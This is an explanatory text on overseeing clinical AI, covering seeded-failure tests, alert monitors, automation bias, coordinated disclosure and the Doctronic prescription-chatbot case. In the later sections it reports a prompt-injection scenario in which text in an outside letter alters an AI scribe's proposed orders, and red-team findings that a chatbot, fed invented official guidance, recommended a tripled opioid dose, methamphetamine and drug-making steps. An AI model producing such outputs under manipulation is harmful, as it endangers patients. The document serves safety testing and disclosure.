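Human approval covers cases that no rule anticipates, but a signature doesn't show how much the signer read. Marcus Schabacker, who heads the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, made this point about X-rays in November, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). A hospital can require a clinician to look at every AI-interpreted image, but if the clinician only glances at it, the hospital still won't know how often reviewers catch serious errors. The hospital has to decide what reviewers should check and then audit whether the check works.

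A log doesn't prevent faults, but the hospital needs one to find the other patients affected by a fault. For the scribe, the log should hold the transcript, the model version, the draft, the doctor's changes and the time of each step. A good test is to give one faulty order to somebody outside the team and ask them to work out from the log where the error began and which other patients it may have affected. Alerts need a similar test, because an alert sent to a shared inbox over a weekend might not be read in time.

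Rollback means returning to an earlier version. Testers should time it and make sure the earlier version is still available, since the model provider may have retired it. Rolling back the software doesn't cancel the orders it has already produced, so someone has to find and cancel those.

Finally, staff must be able to switch the scribe off. Health Data Management points out that overriding one output, suspending the system across a unit and declaring it safe to use again are separate decisions, which different people may need to make. A doctor can reject a single order but probably shouldn't decide when to restart the scribe for the whole hospital. Switching it off helps only if staff can still do the work themselves. The University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements*, which uses an automated drug pump in intensive care as its example, recommends manual override and training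 that keeps clinicians' core skills in use.

### Seeded-failure tests

A seeded-failure test measures how well these controls work together. Testers mix known unsafe outputs with safe ones in a staging system, then record how many unsafe outputs are caught, by which control or person, and how quickly.

American hospitals have tested ordinary prescribing software in a similar way since 2009. In a test run by the Leapfrog Group, a hospital enters invented patients into its record system. A clinician then orders drugs for them that could cause serious harm and records whether the system gives a warning or blocks the order. Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020) explain in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* that almost all the dangerous orders come from real incidents in which patients were injured or died, even where a pharmacist had reviewed the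 order. The test also includes harmless orders, and Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many alerts on them, so that a system can't get full marks by warning about everything.

The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. Systems caught nearly every order that conflicted with a recorded allergy, but only a third of those that were unsafe because of the patient's diagnosis. Higher scores also seem to reflect safer care. Classen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which each 5% increase in score was associated with four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions, although hospitals with better software may also be more careful in other ways.

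Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*, used the same test to compare the maker's version of a drug database with the versions hospitals run. With every alert switched on, the database scored 94%. The hospitals using it averaged 65.7% in 2018, with scores ranging from 24.2% to 100%. The brand of record system explained about 0.1% of the variation, so most of it presumably came from local choices about which alerts to keep.

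Wolters Kluwer, which makes the database, employs some of the authors and has an interest in attributing the fault to configuration. The 94% is also an unrealistic target, because a hospital that left every alert on would probably overwhelm its doctors. But the range is hard to dismiss. A hospital that relies on a database's published performance could be running a version that catches a quarter of dangerous orders.

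Hospitals take the Leapfrog test on their live systems, where their local alert settings apply. The rheumatology clinic is using a staging copy, so an engineer should first confirm that its alert settings match those on the live system.

#### A seeded test of the scribe

The clinic's team collects 40 unsafe drafts, mostly ones that the scribe produced during earlier testing. Some contain a wrong order and others leave out something vital. The team mixes them with 360 safe drafts and gives 50 to each of eight doctors, who have agreed in general terms to practice sessions that may include faults. Five of each doctor's drafts are unsafe. Accepted orders continue through the staging copy of the ordering system to a pharmacist. The results might look like this:

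| Check | Unsafe drafts or orders arriving | Caught | Share caught | Typical time after the draft appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 40 | 18 | 45% | 2 minutes |
| Ordering system | 22 | 8 | 36% | 3 minutes |
| Pharmacist | 14 | 8 | 57% | 3 hours |
| Nobody | 6 | – | – | – |

Six of the 40 seeded drafts get through, or 15%. With so few seeds, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 30%, so the team should read the six drafts before discussing the percentage. The drafts may share a fault that the clinic can fix, such as a missing allergy.

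The speed of a check matters more for some drugs than for others. One tablet of methotrexate on the wrong day is unlikely to kill anyone, so a pharmacist who notices the error after three hours has noticed in time. A check that slow would be useless for an injection that a nurse gives within ten minutes.

The team should also count how many safe drafts the doctors made worse. It should treat the 45% as an overestimate, because a doctor who finds two dangerous drafts among her first 20 will start looking for a third, whereas in ordinary work she might not see one for months.

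Planting false errors in practice sessions is a good way for hospitals to measure staff attention, but doing it permanently to keep staff alert is unproven. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested this approach in simulated breast screening, mostly with undergraduates. Fake targets made people find more of the real ones, but when the targets were hard to see, people also raised more false alarms and became no better at telling targets from non-targets. Trained radiologists might respond differently, but this has not been shown.

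### Why most alerts are false

A hospital may add a monitor, software that reads every draft and flags those that look unsafe. If 100 of the next 100,000 drafts are unsafe, a monitor that catches 90% of unsafe drafts and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones will flag 90 unsafe drafts and 999 safe ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe drafts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe drafts | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
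| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts (8.3%) are for unsafe drafts. Safe drafts outnumber unsafe ones by about 1,000 to 1, so even a small error rate on safe drafts produces most of the alerts.

Whether this is acceptable depends on the workload. If the hospital's doctors use the scribe for 1,000 notes a day, the monitor raises about 11 alerts a day, ten of them false. A pharmacist who needs three minutes for each could review them in about half an hour. If the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of safe drafts, she would get about 51 alerts a day, fewer than 2% of them real, and would probably start dismissing them without checking. If she dismissed a fifth of the real alerts this way, the effective catch rate would fall from 90% to 72%.

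Reducing false alarms raises the share of alerts that are real far more than catching a few more errors does. If the monitor caught 99% of unsafe drafts instead of 90%, that share would rise only from 8.3% to 9.0%. If it still caught 90% but wrongly flagged 0.1% of safe drafts instead of 1%, the share would rise to about 47%. The ten missed drafts are still a reason to want a higher catch rate, but staff won't notice that improvement in their daily work.

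A seeded test can hide this problem. With 100 unsafe drafts and 100 safe ones, the same monitor would raise about 91 alerts, 90 of them real. A supplier could truthfully advertise that 99% of the monitor's alerts were correct. A hospital should ask for the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately and apply them to its own estimate of how often drafts are unsafe. Measuring the false-alarm rate also takes many more than 100 safe drafts, because a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of safe drafts has a 37% chance of flagging none in a sample of 100.

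If the monitor is a language model, its catch rate can depend heavily on its instructions. *One note in three* used AI models to review candidate errors in 565 notes from the three scribes. Changing only the review instruction raised the share of candidates that the reviewers confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Even under the same strict instruction, one model flagged 27.8% of the sampled notes and another flagged 54.8%. The hospital therefore has to record the monitor's model and instructions along with the scribe's, and repeat the seeded test when either changes.

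### Do clinicians catch AI errors?

Most suppliers rely on a clinician's approval as the last check. Experiments in which researchers plant errors suggest that this check often fails, though the failure rate varies widely.

The study closest to the scribe's situation, published by Biro and colleagues in 2025, involved AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises it. Twenty primary care doctors each edited 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. On average they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor addressed all four, yet 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy. Epocrates reports that the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, so many of the misses probably involved little or no checking.

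Human review works much better in some settings. *For the record*, a review of research on voice scribes, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked speech-recognition notes. Misheard words may be easier to catch because they often make a sentence look odd. The paper warns that omissions are harder to spot. In one simulation, clinicians took an average of four and a half minutes to edit each draft, which is time few busy clinics can spare.

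#### Wrong advice

Clinicians also have to reject an AI's diagnosis when it is wrong. In a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers gave half of the doctors advice that was deliberately wrong in three of the cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored an average of 14 percentage points lower than the other group after statistical adjustment. If the wrong advice lowered scores only in the three cases that contained it, the loss in those cases averaged about 28 points.

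All the doctors in the trial had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They were free to ignore the AI's advice, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% used it. The trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors would be better off without the tool. An AI that is wrong in half of its cases is also worse than any a hospital would knowingly buy.

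Experience only partly protects clinicians against incorrect AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found a smaller effect: incorrect AI feedback on X-rays reduced accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students.

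#### Explanations, sources and warnings

Showing reviewers why the AI gave its answer may not be enough to protect them from its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

Citations can make doctors more likely to accept an AI's wrong answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer questions alone and again after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. The errors were the AI's own rather than planted. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers while abandoning 23 right ones. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source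 seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. These numbers are small, and the doctors judged the sources for themselves, so harder questions may explain some of the difference. Even so, a seeded test should include some unsafe drafts with a convincing reference.

Warnings about AI errors help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had been warned later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of those who hadn't, but noticing that an AI sometimes errs is much easier than identifying which answer is wrong.

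A warning tied to the particular case looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of 72 doctors, again with errors in three of six cases. Half saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each answer, a traffic light based on the average rating from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The light can also be wrong if the three models make the same mistake.

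#### Altered scans

Reviewers do worst when someone has deliberately hidden the error. *CT-GAN* (2019) tested whether three radiologists, with two to seven years of experience, would notice when researchers had added signs of cancer to lung CT scans or removed them. They read 80 scans without knowing the purpose of the test, and diagnosed the unaltered ones almost perfectly. On average, the added cancers deceived them 99.2% of the time and the removals 95.8%.

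The researchers then told the radiologists about the alterations and gave them 20 more scans. Added cancers still deceived them 70% of the time, and removed cancers 90%. They also suspected genuine scans and had little confidence in their answers, so in practice they might not have reported their suspicions. The second round included only ten altered scans, and both the technology and radiologists' awareness of it have changed since 2019. Still, reading scans more carefully seems a poor defence against an altered image that looks real. A digital signature, added when the scanner creates the file, is a better control because it lets software detect any later change.

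#### Why real errors are harder to study

Most of these experiments planted errors because real ones can be rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. A clinic could watch a good system for months and still see too few errors to judge its reviewers. Planting errors solves that problem, but it can't reproduce the long run of correct answers that leads a doctor to stop checking.

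### Why several checks may not be enough

If one check misses 10% of unsafe outputs, it is tempting to add two more and multiply:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If three checks each miss 10% of unsafe outputs and their misses are independent, one unsafe output in 1,000 gets through all three. Independent means that an error that has passed one check is no more likely than any other to pass the next. If the checks tend to miss the same errors, the later ones receive mainly errors that are hard to catch. Suppose the second check misses half of what the first let through, and the third misses 80% of what is left. Then 4% get through (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04), 40 times as many as if the misses were independent. If all three miss exactly the same errors, 10% get through, the same as with one check.

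The clinic can test for overlap by also sending all 40 unsafe orders straight to the ordering system. Suppose the system stops 24 of them, or 60%. In the full test, it stopped only 8 of the 22 that the doctors had missed, or 36%. If the two checks were independent, about 9 of those 22 orders would have reached the pharmacist, instead of 14.

Checks often overlap because they use the same information. If an AI scribe wrote both an order and the note behind it, a pharmacist who compares the two will find that they agree. The altered CT scans also misled an AI for lung cancer screening, so using it as a second reader would have given a hospital no extra protection. Clinicians can influence the AI too. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) compared models' diagnoses in 61 cases before and after they received a clinician's view, which was helpful in some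 runs and deliberately misleading in others. Both kinds of view influenced the models. If a doctor types in her suspicion and the AI agrees, it may only be repeating her view rather than confirming it.

People also check less carefully when they know that someone else will check. A rheumatologist expects the pharmacist to catch a bad dose, and the pharmacist assumes that the rheumatologist intended the dose she signed for.

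Checks work better when each uses a different source of information. The pharmacist can compare the order with the last prescription the patient collected, which the scribe did not affect. A receptionist can ask the patient how often she takes her tablets. If she answers "on Mondays" and the label reads "daily", the receptionist can catch the error even if the doctor, the ordering system and the pharmacist have all missed it.

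### Monitoring and incident reports

A seeded test covers only one week in the clinic and one version of the scribe. After that, the hospital depends on monitoring and staff reports of problems.

Ordinary incident reporting doesn't suit AI very well. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) point out in *AI Safety in Health Systems* that patients and families are often the first to notice harm, but patients usually can't see the AI tools a hospital uses. A patient who receives the wrong tablets will complain about them, probably without knowing that software proposed the order, and the nurse who files the report may not know either.

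Duke Health in North Carolina has added an AI flag to its existing safety report form. If someone ticks it, a clinical reviewer, a member of the AI oversight team and the people responsible for the tool join the normal investigation. They record near misses as well as injuries. Staff don't have to learn a new system, but they still have to suspect that AI was involved. Joyce and colleagues also recommend a searchable list of every AI tool in use, so that an investigator could check for AI involvement even if the reporter left the box blank.

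The hospital should set thresholds for suspending a tool's functions before anyone has a reason to argue about them. For example, if one order for daily methotrexate reaches the pharmacist, the hospital could suspend the scribe's order proposals but let it continue drafting notes. Joyce and colleagues want each tool to have a plan like this for pausing it, including a substitute way of working.

Reports count only the errors that people notice, so a month with few reports may mean that the scribe has improved or that the doctors have stopped reading its notes. A seeded test, which measures how many planted errors the doctors catch, can help distinguish the two. If doctors corrected nine dangerous orders in a month and the test found that they catch 45%, the scribe probably produced about 20 and the doctors missed 11. This estimate is rough because planted errors may be easier or harder to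 spot than real ones, but it gives the hospital a stronger reason to review that month's notes than the nine reports alone.

One hospital may see a rare fault only once. ECRI has opened its national problem-reporting network to errors and near misses involving AI, and Schabacker said in November that reports had begun to arrive. AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care* describes ECRI's survey of 124 people working in healthcare quality, safety, risk and compliance. Nearly a third had seen AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected care. The survey doesn't measure how often such errors occur per patient, and people who have seen a problem may be more likely to answer.

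ECRI also has an FDA contract to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in hospitals over time. It is still looking for hospitals to take part, and Schabacker gave no timetable. For now, each hospital has to use its own evidence to decide when a suspended system is safe to use again. In the rheumatology clinic, the clinical safety officer could require the supplier to explain the fault and then rerun the 40 unsafe drafts, plus the one that caused the suspension.

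## Reporting a flaw: coordinated disclosure and the Doctronic case

When the rheumatology clinic suspends its scribe, it protects its own patients, but other hospitals are still using the same product. They need a warning, and somebody has to fix the fault. Coordinated disclosure, which means reporting the fault privately first and publishing it later, is the usual way to do both without helping attackers.

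Coordinated disclosure is easiest when the tester and the vendor already have a contract. In January 2026, a security company found flaws in a chatbot made by Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah. The disclosure went badly, and the security company had to report the flaws through customer support.

### From private report to publication

Suppose the clinic's testers find that text in an outside letter changes the scribe's proposed orders in 14 of 50 attempts. They first report this privately to the supplier. Many companies publish an address for security reports. If the supplier doesn't, the testers should ask for a contact before sending details, because dozens of people may read a general inbox. The report includes the version, the time of each attempt, the number of attempts that worked and the possible harm to a patient. The testers have to explain that harm because a security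 engineer may not know, for example, that daily methotrexate can kill.

The supplier then acknowledges the report. An automatic email confirms only that the report arrived, so a useful acknowledgement comes from a named person who has read it and says when they will write again.

Next, the supplier tries to reproduce the flaw. If the trick works 28% of the time, an engineer who tries it three times has about a 37% chance of seeing it fail every time (0.72^3), and may reject the report in good faith. The testers can prevent this by saying how many attempts the engineer should make.

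A full fix may take months, but an interim control can often start the same day. The supplier could stop the scribe from reading outside letters, or switch off its order proposals. Either would make the scribe less useful, so the supplier should ask a few of its hospitals which one they could work with.

Hospitals should hear about the flaw before the public does, so they have time to apply the interim control and search their logs for patients already affected. The notice should identify the product and what to switch off, but it doesn't have to explain how to exploit the flaw. If patients are in danger now, the supplier should send this notice before it has a fix, and perhaps before it has finished confirming the flaw.

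Publication comes last, on the agreed date. It lets hospitals that missed the notice catch up, and lets other suppliers check their own products.

### Deadlines

A supplier with no deadline can put off an awkward fix for years, so most experienced reporters give a publication date at the start. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled software flaws since 1988, normally publishes details of a flaw 45 days after it receives a report, whether or not a fix exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in many companies' products, allows 90 days. If the company fixes the flaw sooner, the team usually publishes 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it.

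For medical devices already in use, the FDA's 2016 guidance suggests a faster schedule. If a flaw creates an uncontrolled risk to patients, the manufacturer should tell its customers within 30 days and supply a fix within 60.

Even cooperative companies can take much longer. According to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), the security company Varonis found in November 2025 that someone who took over one chatbot on Google's cloud could silently read its conversations and impersonate it. Google patched the flaw in June 2026, and it became public in July. Unless Varonis waited a long time to report it, Google took far longer than the 90 days its own researchers give other companies. Varonis found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the patch, so the delay may have done no harm.

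The right deadline depends partly on how easily someone else could find the same flaw. Keeping it quiet for another three months probably protects patients if a specialist needed six months to find it, but mainly protects the supplier's reputation if anybody could find it in an afternoon.

### When to bring in a neutral coordinator

A coordinator is an organisation that passes reports between the finder and the companies involved. It can find the right contact at a company that doesn't answer reports, keep the finder's name private, and set a disclosure date if the two sides can't agree on one. The CERT Coordination Center does this for software in general. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also coordinates reports about medical devices and publishes advisories on them. If a vendor doesn't respond, the agency may publish as early as 45 days after first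 trying to reach it.

Coordinators cannot force a company to fix a flaw. They have influence because companies know the coordinator will publish it. Coordinators handle security flaws, so they may turn away a report that a chatbot tells patients with chest pain to rest when nobody is trying to manipulate it. In that case the finder can try the regulator, if the product is a medical device, or ECRI's reporting network for AI errors.

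A clinic that has a good relationship with its supplier seldom needs a coordinator. Involving one becomes worthwhile when the supplier has stopped answering or disputes the flaw, or when the flaw affects too many companies for the finder to contact them all.

### The legal duty on device makers

Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires the maker of a device that can connect to the internet to have procedures for coordinated disclosure. These must be part of a plan, given to the FDA, for finding and dealing with security flaws after the device goes on sale. The maker must also supply patches, on a regular cycle for ordinary flaws and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks.

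The FDA interprets the law broadly. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* says that a device with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth counts even if nobody has connected it to a network. The law firm adds that failing to maintain the required security processes is now a prohibited act. Misleading the government about security can lead to a separate case under the False Claims Act. Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, settled such a case after a whistleblower alleged that it had ignored flaws in its products. That case relied on older quality rules, but Morgan Lewis expects section 524B to give prosecutors a clearer basis for such cases.

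The duty has gaps that matter to anyone reporting a flaw. The law sets no specific deadline for a company to answer a report, and it doesn't protect the person who sends one. The FDA's guidance doesn't explain how makers of old devices that can no longer be updated should comply. The section also doesn't cover software that isn't legally a medical device, which may include many health chatbots.

### What is harder with AI

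#### No version to patch

After an advisory about an infusion pump, hospitals can replace version 4.1 with version 4.2. An AI scribe hosted on outside servers may have no version number visible to the hospital, and the supplier may try to fix a flaw by adding a sentence to the model's instructions. In that case, the hospital has no update to install and no way to check the fix.

Another advantage is that the supplier can change the product for every hospital in one afternoon, whereas with pumps some hospitals would still be running the old version a year later. But a change to the instructions may block only the reported wording, so the retest should include variations that the supplier hasn't seen. If the doctored letter worked in 14 of 50 attempts before the change and none of 50 afterwards, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, by the rule of three. An AI advisory that describes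 a flaw as fixed should include figures like these.

AI inside a regulated device does have a version, but Morgan Lewis points out that a software change may need a new submission to the FDA. That could leave hospitals relying on an interim control for some time.

#### One flaw in many products

If the doctored letter works because of how the underlying model processes text, it may work on every product built on that model. Only the model provider knows all the customers who use the model, and the testers may have no contact at the provider. The harm also differs between products, since the same trick might produce a dangerous order in the scribe and a nonsensical paragraph in a tool that writes appointment reminders.

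Telling every affected company privately is difficult because twenty companies will not finish their fixes on the same day, and the first to announce its fix may reveal the flaw in the other 19. Shared hosting can also put other systems at risk. In the Varonis case, an attacker who had taken over one chatbot could sometimes interfere with others in the same Google Cloud project.

A company can also close a report of a widely shared weakness with the excuse that all language models have it, which is often true. A better report focuses on what the particular product lets the model do, because the company controls that.

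#### No agreed severity scale

Security teams usually rate flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The score depends on how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much it damages a system's secrecy, accuracy or availability. The research organisation MITRE has written a guide to using the scoring system for medical devices. The guide works reasonably well for a pump that an intruder can reprogram.

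The scoring system works less well for a chatbot that recommends a lethal dose after a user has misled it. One engineer could call this flaw minor because the user has affected only his own conversation, while another could call it critical because someone might take the drug. The system also has no simple way to score a trick that works once in 50 attempts. Several groups have proposed scales for AI, but the industry has not adopted one.

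Until that happens, the finder can describe four things instead of giving the flaw a single score: how badly it could hurt a patient (using the NHS classes from the clinic's hazard list), how often the trick works, who is in a position to try it, and which controls would still have to fail before a patient is harmed. Two people who disagree about whether the score should be 6 or 9 may well agree on all four.

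### A warning that hospitals can't use

On 1 October, Zorz (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that Google's new AI model had found a critical flaw in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and earlier leading models had missed it. The cloud-security company Wiz was using the model in a programme that scans critical public infrastructure for dangerous exposures and fixes them for free.

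Google didn't name the software or say whether anyone had patched it. The news reached hospital managers the next day through *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software* (Bruce, 2026), which didn't name the vendor either.

Google was right to withhold the name if the flaw was still open, but in that case it would have been better to say nothing until the fix was out. Attackers learned from the announcement, which was part of a product launch, that such a flaw existed and that an AI model could find it. A hospital that read about the Argon finding could only write to each of its suppliers and ask whether Google or Wiz had been in touch. Project Zero began trying a more useful approach in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the company and the product but gives no technical details, so users know to expect a fix.

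### The Doctronic case

Doctronic is a New York company that runs a telehealth clinic in all 50 US states and a public chatbot. Utah's AI office signed an agreement with it in October 2025, according to Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the partnership on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), describing it as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in prescription renewal decisions.

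Three days later Mindgard, a London company that grew out of Lancaster University and sells AI security testing, examined the public chatbot. It did not test the system that handles renewals in Utah, and much of the later argument was about the difference between the two.

#### What went wrong in the chatbot

The chatbot recommended three times the usual dose of the opioid OxyContin, suggested methamphetamine as a treatment and repeated false claims about vaccines, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*. MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* reported that it also gave instructions for making illegal drugs. When it recommended the OxyContin dose, the chatbot had accepted invented official guidance as real. Aaron Portnoy, Mindgard's chief product officer, told Axios that systems like this were among the easiest he had ever broken.

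A clinician might recognise such an answer by a dose outside the normal range or a cited authority she can't find. Software can catch the dose more reliably by comparing it with a drug database that the conversation can't change. The more worrying possibility is that a doctor receives a summary of a manipulated conversation and reads it as ordinary medical history. Axios reported that a malicious user could influence such summaries.

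#### Thirty-nine days

The dates come from the timeline in Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Mindgard begins its test and finds the flaws the same day |
| 23 January | Mindgard files a support ticket asking how to report them, and follows up by email. A member of staff asks for details, receives a PDF and replies that the internal team has it |
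| 25 January | An automated message closes the ticket |
| 27 January | Mindgard replies that the problem remains and that it intends to publish |
| 29 January | A second automated message closes the ticket |
| 3 March | Mindgard publishes, 39 days after its report |

A person at Doctronic replied to the report within hours and passed it on, but the process failed after that. Support software often closes tickets that have had no further activity. This is dangerous for security flaws, though it makes sense for routine requests such as forgotten passwords. Doctronic could have avoided the failure with a separate security address and a rule that only the security team may close a report.

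Mindgard's handling also had weaknesses. It waited two weeks to report flaws it had found in a day, although patients were using the product. Its timeline lists no contact with Doctronic between 29 January and publication, and none at any point with a coordinator or Utah's AI office. The state was the obvious body to contact because it could have paused the pilot or required the company to respond.

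Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Axios that the company takes security research seriously and welcomes "responsible disclosure". Mindgard said the flaws could still be exploited when it published its findings.

#### Is the pilot system different?

Pavelle told MedCity News that the Utah system "is structurally different from what was tested". He said it takes the medication from the patient's records, can only renew what a clinician has already prescribed, and checks doses against outside databases. Cases with unusual behaviour go to a doctor. The system works from a list of about 190 drugs, which excludes controlled drugs such as OxyContin, and it can't change a dose, whatever the chatbot writes. He and his co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, also said that Mindgard had found no new risk, because every language model can produce unsafe text under this kind of pressure.

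Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, agreed that the weakness was general and called it an indictment of the whole industry. On the pilot system, he told MedCity News that Mindgard could neither confirm nor rule out that a separate version of the chatbot existed.

If Pavelle's description is accurate, it is a good answer to the most alarming finding. A limit in ordinary software holds whatever the model outputs, so the tripled opioid dose would have appeared on the screen but not in a prescription. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) called the difference between the systems reassuring but not conclusive. That seems right, because no independent party has reported attacking the pilot system.

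His answer also leaves out the danger that the system could renew a drug the patient should no longer take, which can do harm even if the dose stays the same. Preventing this depends on what the patient tells the system and on the records it can see, which are less complete than Pavelle's account suggests. According to a later memo from Utah's AI office, the pilot relies on a national record of the drugs that pharmacies have dispensed, which lacks most test results and doctors' notes. A patient who wants a renewal could hide a symptom from the system without hacking it, though he could also hide it from a human doctor.

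The two companies could settle much of this with an authorised test of a staging copy of the pilot system. Doctronic would have to allow it, and Utah could make the test a condition of moving to the next phase. Testers would try to get a renewal that the rules forbid, or a summary that misleads the reviewing doctor, and the state could publish how often they succeeded.

#### Utah's assessment

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy told MedCity News that it had known about such risks before the pilot began and had designed the safeguards with them in mind. About three months into the pilot, the office reported that neither the company nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. It had reviewed the red-team report and concluded that the guardrails "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users".

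Mindgard had tested deliberate misuse, so its findings don't contradict that conclusion. The lack of reported incidents is weaker evidence, because the office had received only two monthly reports by then, and a patient harmed by an unsuitable renewal might never connect the harm with the AI. Doctronic also supplied the analyses of cases in which its system and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and it rated none of those cases above "minor-to-moderate risk".

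#### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April, in a letter with 11 signatures, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the programme immediately. The board wrote that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. It was criticising the pilot's design and how the state had treated the board. It didn't mention Mindgard or its findings, so the letter doesn't support either side on the chatbot's flaws.

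State officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and objected that the board may issue such letters only through public meetings. Their main argument was that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They also said that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the state could change or cancel it at any time.

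The argument about physician review is fairly strong for the first phase. But it is incomplete, because doctors who check AI drafts can miss many of the errors, and these doctors work for Doctronic. It applies much less to the later phases, in which the AI's renewals reach patients before a doctor has seen them. The board also had reason to object to being told late, since the state had about three months between signing the agreement and announcing it.

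The clinicians' criticism seems to have influenced the state more than the red-team report did. On 6 May the office proposed changes in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), several of which answered concerns that members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards had raised in public:

- Doctronic would remove flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, and other drugs of that type from its list.
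- Before each refill of the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, or of clopidogrel, which stops blood cells clumping, it would ask about bleeding, recent painkillers and planned operations. Any "yes" would send the patient to a doctor.
- It would not renew short courses of steroids automatically, and patients on long-term prednisone would see a physician at day 60 and every three months after that.
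- Patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill.

The bleeding questions directly address the case of a patient on a blood thinner who has developed a stomach ulcer. They work only if the patient knows about the bleeding and answers truthfully.

The office also considered requiring access to the patient's full medical record. It decided instead that Doctronic should recommend access or a free telehealth appointment, and record why patients decline. A strict rule could shut out people without a regular doctor, who make up 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate. However, the memo concedes that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats.

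The office also proposed changes to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the limit lifted for claims about renewals, which would give Doctronic more reason to read security reports.

#### Where the pilot stands

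The pilot was still in its first phase around August 2026, seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state had started an independent review and set up a working group with the medical board. Doctronic had talked to regulators in Arizona. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Section 524B is therefore unlikely to force Doctronic to improve its disclosure procedures.

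Utah's published results from the first five months show that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, or about 6.5% of all requests, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then reviewed these cases, and Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two accepted the renewal 97% of the time.

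The 97% figure is generous because it counts a case as approved if either doctor approved it, even if the other had doubts. A safety team would look hardest at the cases that worried either doctor. The figures also come from a small sample that Doctronic's own physicians reviewed, and the sample covers ordinary requests, so it can't show how the system would respond to someone trying to deceive it.

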